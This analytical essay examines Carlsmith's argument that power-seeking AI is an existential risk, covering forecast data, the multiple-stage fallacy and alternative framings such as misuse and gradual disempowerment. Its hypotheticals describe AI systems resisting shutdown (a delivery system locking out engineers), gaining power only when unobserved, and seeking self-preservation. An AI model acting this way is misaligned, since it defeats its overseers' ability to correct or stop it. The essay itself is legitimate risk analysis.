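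Carlsmith wrote that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, but that one person can keep to a single interpretation throughout. He also wrote that the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment seemed less ambiguous.

Garfinkel found even that concept fuzzy. He asked whether it would cover the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which software copies of human minds hold most of the power. Carlsmith answered that this depends on whether the copies count as human and on how deliberately people handed power to them. Garfinkel also imagined an AI system that acts as though it cares about human welfare but resists being shut down, like a benign dictator. Someone who counts life under that system as disempowerment should give premise 5 a higher probability and premise 6 a lower one.

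### The superforecaster study

Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review the report. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them AI experts, answered the questions independently. They then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, joined by other superforecasters. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

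| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, working alone | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Power-Seeking | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Total, as given | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

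The last two rows differ because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. If one person gives two premises 90% and 10%, another gives them 50% and 50%, and a third gives them 10% and 90%, the median for each premise is 50%, and the product of those medians is 25%. But the three people's own totals are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. For the superforecasters, the product of the medians was three times the stated total at first and a fifth of it by May 2023, so the premise medians are only a rough guide to what any of them believed.

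Some people's estimates are also inconsistent. One AI expert's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 0.007%, but the same expert gave an overall probability of 5%. This kind of mismatch could occur if someone estimated the later premises without assuming that the earlier ones were true.

The superforecasters gave a higher probability than Carlsmith to premise 3, that alignment will be hard, and a lower one to premise 4, which is what a wider definition of misalignment would produce. One expert gave premise 3 a probability of 100% and premise 4 a probability of 0.001%. But a different definition can't explain the whole gap between the superforecasters' estimates and Carlsmith's. Their May 2023 medians imply a 14.5% chance that both premises hold, compared with his 26%. The gap is much larger for premises 5 and 6, which have a combined probability of 2% for the superforecasters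 and 38% for Carlsmith. They therefore disagree with him mainly about what would happen if alignment did prove hard.

Carlsmith and the superforecasters may differ on premise 6 partly because they disagree about values. Carlsmith regards the premise as largely a matter of philosophy, because it concerns how bad it would be for AI systems to take power from people permanently. This made him less willing to defer to the superforecasters' estimate of 40%.

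Another AI expert answered every question twice, once under each of two definitions of strategic awareness. Comparing the two sets of answers would directly show how the definition affected the expert's estimates, but Carlsmith averaged them in the published table because the double entries were distorting the medians.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response. The written reviews hadn't changed his view much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where their record is less well established.

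### Whether six premises are too many

Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's estimate is too low because of its format, which multiplies the probabilities of several premises. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each premise a probability near 50%. An argument with n premises then yields about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three premises and 1.6% for six, whatever the argument is about. Soares found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. This error is known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

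When Soares tried the exercise himself, he got 77% using three premises and 69% using six. He thought even the higher figure was probably too low.

He recommends giving later premises more extreme probabilities. If the first few predictions in a long chain come true, whoever made them probably understood something important, so the remaining predictions become more likely. He also suggests estimating the chance of survival as a product. For example, if humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%), the chance of survival is 22.5%.

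Carlsmith found this version helpful but pointed out that it assumes that survival requires all three. People might survive with less time, for example, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem.

He agrees that some underlying factor, such as very rapid AI progress or general incompetence in governments, could make several premises true together. But he sees no obvious reason why the difficulty of alignment should correlate with the quality of society's response. Some claims require several separate things to happen, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterward be struck by lightning. He thinks the argument needs at least three claims: AI arrives, alignment is hard, and people fail. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he adds that not breaking a claim into parts can hide how many separate things it requires.

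Carlsmith's estimate barely changes with the number of premises. When he condensed the argument to three premises, he gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is weak evidence against the objection, though, because he was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

The reviewers give Soares some support. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers multiplied to 0.4%, since he would have predicted a couple of percent, and he thought the format might have biased him downward. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%, partly because he worried about this bias. For all three reviewers, the multiplied figure was lower than their overall judgment, but this doesn't show which method is more accurate.

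Lifland objects that the premises focus attention on whether some set of AI systems will disempower humanity. He would also ask how people could reach a stable situation in which *nobody* deploys such systems. The difference matters when there are many developers, because if ten of them each have an independent 90% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all ten avoid it is only 35%. Carlsmith agreed that the report could say more about the need for a stable situation, but he thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing AI systems that work as intended.

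These objections apply to a different step from the one in the invented example. Widening a definition moves probability between premises but leaves the total unchanged if people adjust every figure it affects. Splitting a claim into more premises also leaves the total unchanged if people estimate the conditional probabilities correctly, but critics who call splitting a fallacy predict that they won't. A reader could make both mistakes at once. Mixing definitions can raise the total and splitting tends to lower it, so the errors could offset each other, and a plausible final number wouldn't show that either step was sound.

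### Different questions about the same risk

Other surveys show that forecasts depend heavily on exactly what the question describes. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by then. Carlsmith notes that the answers are compatible because the thresholds differ, but wonders whether they differ enough to explain the gap.

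In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), another forecasting project, superforecasters gave much lower figures for the same year. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave a 13% chance of AI that could cheaply replace human labor or transform the economy to a similar degree. They gave a 3.8% chance of "transformative AI", defined as AI that leads to a year in which world economic output is more than 15% above its previous peak. Using either figure instead of the 80% for premise 1 would give a very different total.

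The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that the groups agreed more closely when asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that AI would cause human extinction, a major decline in population or very low self-reported well-being. People who disagree about an AI takeover in the coming decades may therefore agree that AI could eventually do great harm. But the broader question covered both more outcomes and a longer period, so the result doesn't show which change mattered more.

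A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* similarly expects high probability estimates when a question asks whether the future will fall short of its maximum potential. The commenter reasons that people are unlikely to arrange the future perfectly and that small differences at the start could have huge effects. A high estimate may therefore reflect a demanding standard for success more than a strong expectation that AI systems will seize power.

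The questions describe different events, so these differences don't show that people respond irrationally to wording. To measure the effect of wording alone, researchers would have to describe the same event in different words to randomly chosen groups.

### Definitions, timelines and human response

A rough way to test which premises account for the reviewers' disagreement is to replace their figures for some premises with Carlsmith's and keep their own for the rest. The table uses the product of the premise probabilities for each of ten reviewers. It leaves out the second anonymous reviewer, who didn't answer premise 3, and Thorstad, whose very low total would dominate the comparison.

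| Premises on which everyone adopts Carlsmith's figures | Lowest total | Highest total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 69% | 170 |
| 1 (timelines) | 0.9% | 53% | 60 |
| 3 and 4 (misalignment and large-scale damage) | 0.5% | 21% | 40 |
| 5 (disempowerment) | 0.5% | 29% | 54 |

No single part of the argument explains the spread. If reviewers fully agreed on premises 3 and 4, where the definition of misalignment matters most, their estimates would still differ by a factor of forty. Definitions also explain only part of the disagreement on those two premises, because reviewers disagree about how hard alignment is and how soon people would notice failures. The ratios are rough, since each depends on only two reviewers.

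Thorstad's overall estimate would change the most. With Carlsmith's figures for premises 3 and 4, it would rise from 0.00002% to about 0.02%. That is still less than 1/200 of Carlsmith's estimate, mainly because Thorstad gives disempowerment a probability of only 0.5%. So even if his doubts about the definitions fully explain his 0.1% on premise 3, they can't explain all of his disagreement with Carlsmith.

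Definitions also affect Soares's estimate. He used his own concept of a dangerous AI system, one that can carry out long and deep chains of thought, and said this might explain some of his apparent disagreement with Carlsmith. He also has a looser standard for planning. He thinks any system that can design a working nanomachine must be concentrating on how to produce real-world effects, and he counts that as planning in pursuit of an objective.

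Carlsmith was sympathetic but asked whether planning of that kind would lead a system to seek power. A squirrel stores nuts for the winter without looking for other ways to survive it, and an AI system might be similarly inflexible outside its usual task. Soares doubts that an inflexible system could do such difficult engineering. If he is right, his looser definition doesn't exaggerate the danger, because any system that could do the work would be flexible enough to worry about. Agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle this disagreement, which is about what advanced engineering requires.

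Soares and Carlsmith disagree most about what would happen after people deployed misaligned systems. In the three-premise version, Soares gives a 95% chance that these systems would cause an existential catastrophe, and Carlsmith gives 20%. Soares expects few useful warnings because he thinks few AI systems would be able to do $1 trillion of damage but unable to kill everyone. He also thinks people would waste any warnings that came. He cites the coronavirus pandemic, which he describes as a $10 trillion warning, and he expected that it would not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

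Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling. But he pointed to the strong public reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which did far less harm. If a rogue AI system killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, he would expect research bans and intense international cooperation.

Timelines matter most for Wallace, who gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being possible by 2070. With Carlsmith's 65%, Wallace's total would be 11% instead of 2%. All of these estimates date from 2023 or earlier, and Carlsmith has since written that existing AI agents meet many of the conditions on a closely related list. If Wallace now gave premise 1 a probability of 95% and changed nothing else, his total would be 16%. But he would probably have to reconsider the later premises too, since there would be less time to work on alignment if APS systems arrived earlier.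 Soares, for instance, would give humanity much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070.

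## Whether the argument survives without the contested terms

One way to test how much the disputed words matter is to argue for the same conclusion without them. If an argument can do this without "objectives" or "alignment", objections to those words do little to weaken the case for that conclusion. The objections are more serious if attempts to avoid the words keep relying on them.

### Without agency or objectives

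In a footnote, Carlsmith outlines a version that doesn't mention planning or objectives. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. A system behaves in ways that promote outcomes of type X across a wide range of complex circumstances.
2. We should expect this behavior to generalize to circumstance C.
3. In C, seeking power would promote outcomes of type X.
4. So we should expect the system to seek power in C.

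("Seek" has to mean only that the system acts in ways that gain or keep power. Otherwise the word brings objectives back in.)

Suppose a company trains a system to keep deliveries on time, and the system does so through strikes, snowstorms and road closures. One week, it can stay on schedule only by locking out the engineers who want to take it offline for repairs. If its success at keeping deliveries on time carries over to that week, it will lock them out, regardless of how it works internally.

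This version avoids the dispute over whether AI systems are coherent agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make a similar argument about systems that run on competing rules of thumb instead of one consistent goal. Training keeps the rules that prove useful, so they could include dangerous ways of gaining power even if the system can't plan. (They expect very advanced AI to plan anyway, since a neural network can learn to plan internally even if nobody designed it to.)

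The argument depends mostly on line 2. The delivery system's record fits the pattern "on time by any means", but if its trainers penalized it for locking people out, the record also fits "on time without locking anyone out". Carlsmith admits that the case for expecting power-seeking seems weaker if training selected for X *without* observable power-seeking of the wrong kind, but he does not say how much weaker.

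Behavior can also persist in new circumstances where it no longer promotes the outcome it was selected for. Carlsmith mentions a simulation by Ackley and Littman in which creatures evolved to hide in trees from predators. They became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them. The delivery system might similarly keep planning routes while the engineers took it offline, because planning routes had always worked.

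The word "observable" matters too. Suppose that gaining power would help the system on 1,000 occasions during training. On 900 of them, the trainers would notice and deduct 10 points. On the other 100, the system would gain a point.

| Behavior in training | Total score |
|---|---|
| Never gains power | 0 |
| Gains power whenever it helps | −8,900 |
| Gains power only when nobody will notice | 100 |

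Penalties could train a system to hide the penalized behavior rather than stop it. But to get the top score, the system has to work out what people can see and what it could do without being caught, which is close to what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. The most worrying form of the argument therefore relies on much the same abilities that the rewording was supposed to avoid assuming.

Experiments could test line 2 fairly directly. Researchers would train systems not to gain power in some kinds of situation, then test them in other kinds that the training left out, including some where the systems seem to be unobserved. Outsiders who run shutdown tests on commercial models usually don't know which situations the training covered, so their results are weaker evidence about generalization.

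### Without alignment

Carlsmith also suggests that we could stop talking about alignment and focus on unintended or catastrophic behavior, whatever its source. The simplest way is to delete "because of problems with their objectives" from premises 3 and 4.

The deletion can't make the six premises less likely to all be true, because every future that fits the original wording also fits the shorter one. The shorter wording also covers futures in which AI systems gain power through confusion or faulty reasoning. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face gained access that nobody had meant them to have, and it no longer matters whether they had a bad objective or were copying their peers.

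However, removing the contested terms weakens the argument for the later premises. A pharmacy chain's ordering system might misread a sales report and buy up a whole region's insulin. It would then control something that people badly need, though nobody intended this. When a manager corrected it, the system would cancel the orders. A system that acquired the insulin for a purpose of its own might instead hide the purchases or place them again under another name. The shortened premise 4 covers both systems, but only the second gives any reason to believe premise 5.

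This was why Carlsmith focused on power-seeking to begin with: a system that isn't trying to keep its power is much easier to correct.

Replacing the contested terms with "catastrophic" doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith considers the word too broad, because not every catastrophe grows the way power-seeking can, and also too narrow, because one system's power-seeking may be harmless until many other systems also seek power. The word also risks assuming the conclusion. If premise 4 were that AI systems will behave in ways that are catastrophic for humanity's future, premises 5 and 6 would add little.

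Some harmful things are hard to stop even though they have no goals. Carlsmith notes that pathogens and computer viruses resemble power-seeking AI more closely than nuclear contamination does, though they lack the AI's intelligence. An AI system that copied itself by mistake could spread in the same way that they do. A faulty system that ran a country's payments might stay in use because switching it off would do more harm.

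These mechanisms could plausibly cause $1 trillion of damage. By Soares's figure, the coronavirus pandemic did ten times that, even though the virus had no objectives. But people kept control of their future, partly because the virus couldn't anticipate vaccines. Permanent disempowerment would require the unintended behavior to survive repeated attempts at correction. Researchers can measure how well the behavior survives the corrections they try without settling what causes it. Predicting how a system would respond to untried corrections is harder without some account of what it is aiming at, which the concept of objectives was meant to provide.

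### With people supplying the plans

An AI system without objectives of its own could still be dangerous if people used it to pursue theirs. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning excludes a system that only writes excellent plans on request, but a would-be dictator could carry those plans out. The dictator would provide the ambition and strategic judgment, and the AI would do the hacking, propaganda and weapons research.

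Carlsmith counts agents made up largely of people, such as nations and corporations, as human. Someone might instead count the dictator and the AI together as an APS system and object that nothing has changed. Carlsmith's convention is useful here because it separates two questions that need different evidence. Whether AI systems will want power is uncertain, but it is already clear without theorems or laboratory tests that some people do.

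Obedience also becomes part of the danger, because a dictator can rely only on a system that follows orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a misaligned AI far more capable than people might take over, while an aligned one could give whoever controls it power over everybody else. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although methods that don't are possible in principle.

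Let q be the chance that a powerful system obeys its operator, t the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't, and m the chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is

(1 − q)t + qm

If t is 10% and m is 2%, raising q from 50% to 90% lowers the total risk from 6% to 2.8%, even though the part due to misuse rises from 1% to 1.8%. If m were greater than t, the same improvement in obedience would raise the total risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard good governance as especially important for reducing misuse.

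This danger requires only one of the three parts of the APS definition, advanced capabilities, so it could arrive earlier than the one that concerns Carlsmith. It depends on who will have access to the most capable systems, whether their rivals will have equally good ones, and whether a ruler could do without other people's cooperation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders. An automated force might carry out the orders that people would refuse.

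In such a future, almost everyone could lose power to other people, with the AI doing what its operators intended. Carlsmith's argument excludes this case. Showing that the loss was permanent would also require a further argument, since dictators die and their allies fall out.

### Without a misaligned system

Premises 4 and 5 already allow many AI systems to do the damage together, but those systems still have to seek power in ways that people didn't intend. Kulveit and colleagues drop this requirement. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future "without any coordinated power-seeking", even if each AI system successfully pursued the local goals it had been given.

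Kulveit and colleagues begin with the economy, culture and the state, which they think serve people fairly well at present. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that the systems can't function without people. By the paper's figures, about 60% of US GDP has gone to labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. That reason is weaker in states that live mainly on oil revenue, and their citizens tend to have less say. If AI did most of the work, many more states could end up in that position.

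The obvious remedies may shift the problem elsewhere. A government could tax AI companies and support everyone who lost a job, but people would then depend on a state that needed them less and less. Companies that profit from AI could also use their growing wealth to change laws and public opinion.

Competition puts firms that limit their use of AI at a disadvantage. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One requires people to approve its major decisions and grows by 5% a year, while the other leaves everything to AI and grows by 10%. After 30 years, the cautious firm has more than quadrupled in size, but its share of their combined business has fallen from half to about 20%. After a century, its share is below 1%. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome *relative disempowerment*, in which people may be rich but have less and less influence. In *absolute disempowerment*, people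 might struggle to get land, energy or food, because AI systems could outcompete them for scarce resources.

Unlike the version that drops alignment, this one explains why people might fail to correct the problem even if they saw it: whoever acts first puts themselves at a disadvantage. But it uses the term "alignment" again, which Kulveit and colleagues redefine as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. They apply it to whole economies and states as well as to AI. Since this is a matter of degree, the objection to yes-or-no labels doesn't apply, but alignment becomes harder to measure. They propose tracking indicators such as AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

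Großmann's point that aligned individuals don't necessarily form an aligned group leads to a similar position. Suppose 20 fishing companies each have an AI system that catches as many fish as the law allows, exactly as its owner wants. Together the systems empty the lake, even though each one could be fully aligned by Carlsmith's definition.

Großmann cites De Marzo and colleagues (2026), who counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion and found that pressure to conform could push a whole population toward the opposite opinion. In a study by Nakamura and colleagues (2026), agents shared a cooperative goal, but private communication could lead them to pursue conflicting goals and perform worse as a group. Großmann concedes that these studies use different notions of alignment and that none shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned initially. The studies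 are good evidence that testing systems one at a time isn't enough, but only weak evidence that groups of well-behaved systems will cause a catastrophe.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society moves toward disaster without serious opposition, whereas past major technologies provoked movements, countermovements and political conflict. Jedlička thinks the most consequential disruption may come from how people react to what they believe AI is about to do, possibly before AI can do it. Those reactions could redirect or reverse the process.

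This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and revolutions, and argue that AI would make all of them less effective. But their conclusion depends on these checks weakening faster than opposition would grow, and they don't establish that.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an online post, adds that slow disempowerment would give people time to understand it, and that powerful AI could help them respond if it wasn't severely misaligned. Owners and officials also have selfish reasons to keep control of AI systems that obey them. If they alone succeed, power ends up with a few people, which is closer to the misuse scenario than to the disempowerment of everyone.

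The history of resistance to automation is not very encouraging. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne know of no good example of labor unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in some field. The Luddites failed to keep machines out of the English textile industry. New Jersey still has a law against drivers pumping their own gas, inspired partly by worries about automation, but that is a modest victory. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that if one region banned AI development, the others would gain a large economic lead. Still, people could keep some control over AI without banning it, so the failure of bans doesn't show that every form of resistance would fail.

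### Whether conflict implies destruction

Cappelen and colleagues have also defended a much shorter argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to control their own destiny. Humanity could escape if AI progress stalled, if people banned the research, if the systems' goals kept them from destroying humanity, or if people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each of these possibilities faces serious challenges.

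In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc replies to their doubts about the third. Cappelen and colleagues expect companies to build AI workers that promote some people's welfare over other people's, and infer that AI systems will come into significant conflict with humans. Svarc points out that nation-states also pursue long-term goals, favor their own citizens and come into conflict with others, but this alone doesn't show that powerful states will destroy humanity. One would also have to explain how the conflict leads to destruction.

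Svarc thinks instrumental convergence doesn't fill the gap. A father needs some power to look after his children, but more power isn't always in his interest. The argument would need a stronger premise, which Svarc calls Instrumental Power Risk: for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best chance of getting what it wants overall is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic but say they never meant to prove that alignment will fail. They also think the comparison with states is too comforting, because states deter one another through the serious damage each can do, and people may have no way to deter an AI vastly more powerful than they are. This is a good reply, but it shows only that an AI could get away with destroying humanity, not that it would have a reason to.

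They support the argument by pointing to how people might treat AI. If people kept replacing AI systems, taking the products of their labor and frustrating their goals, a desire for self-preservation would be more likely to end in catastrophe. They propose estimating the probability that an AI will seek power and self-preservation, the probability that people will treat it very badly, and the probability that catastrophe will follow if both happen. Probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, for instance, give a result of 3%. That is enough for their purposes, since they want only to take a few percentage points off the chance that alignment succeeds. But the first estimate concerns whether an AI will seek power, and the third assumes that it does, so although the argument's two premises avoid the disputed terms, the reasons given for them still depend on the idea of power-seeking.

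They also remind Svarc that they are considering thousands of years, over which even nation-states pose a serious risk of extinction. A constant 0.01% annual chance of catastrophe adds up to 0.5% over 50 years and about 26% over 3,000. A high risk over thousands of years may therefore be compatible with a very low risk up to 2070.

Another critic, Leonard Dung, suggested that humanity could also survive if aligned AI systems restrained misaligned ones. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth way to survive. In their simple model, if 40% of powerful AI systems are aligned and all of them bargain peacefully, humanity survives with roughly 40% of the resources. With only one powerful system, humanity has a 40% chance of surviving at all. The advantage of having several systems could disappear if they fought, or if the aligned ones were weaker. Interaction between AI systems can therefore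 protect people as well as harm them, and Großmann's examples leave out the protection.

### The same conclusion or a different risk

If every AI system reliably stopped when its operator told it to, most of the danger would disappear from Carlsmith's original argument and from the versions that drop the term "objectives" or "alignment". A dictator using AI would be no less dangerous, and perhaps more so. Gradual disempowerment could also continue, because nobody would want to be the first to tell their AI systems to stop.

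| Term removed | Replacement premise | Evidence now needed | Strength of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency and objectives | Behavior that promotes some outcome will generalize to situations where power promotes it | How well training against power-seeking carries over to new situations | Same conclusion, with weaker support |
| Alignment | AI systems will gain power in unintended ways, whatever the cause | Whether the behavior survives repeated attempts to correct it | Same conclusion; fair support for large-scale damage, weak support for permanent disempowerment |
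| Planning by the AI | People will use capable, obedient AI to seize power | Who has access, and whether rulers can do without other people | Different risk; strong support for the motive, less for permanence |
| The misaligned system | Competition will replace people until institutions no longer serve them | Whether human influence falls faster than resistance grows | Different risk with a similar outcome; plausible but unsettled |
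| All of the above | Extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity | Why conflict would end in destruction | Broader conclusion over a much longer period; little support until the removed terms return |

The distinction affects how people should combine probabilities. Someone who gives Carlsmith's scenario a 2% chance, a permanent AI-backed dictatorship 3%, and gradual disempowerment 4% would put the total at 9% if at most one could happen. That is close to Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10%, but 7 of the 9 percentage points come from dangers his argument doesn't cover. Better evidence about whether AI systems seek power would directly change only the 2%.
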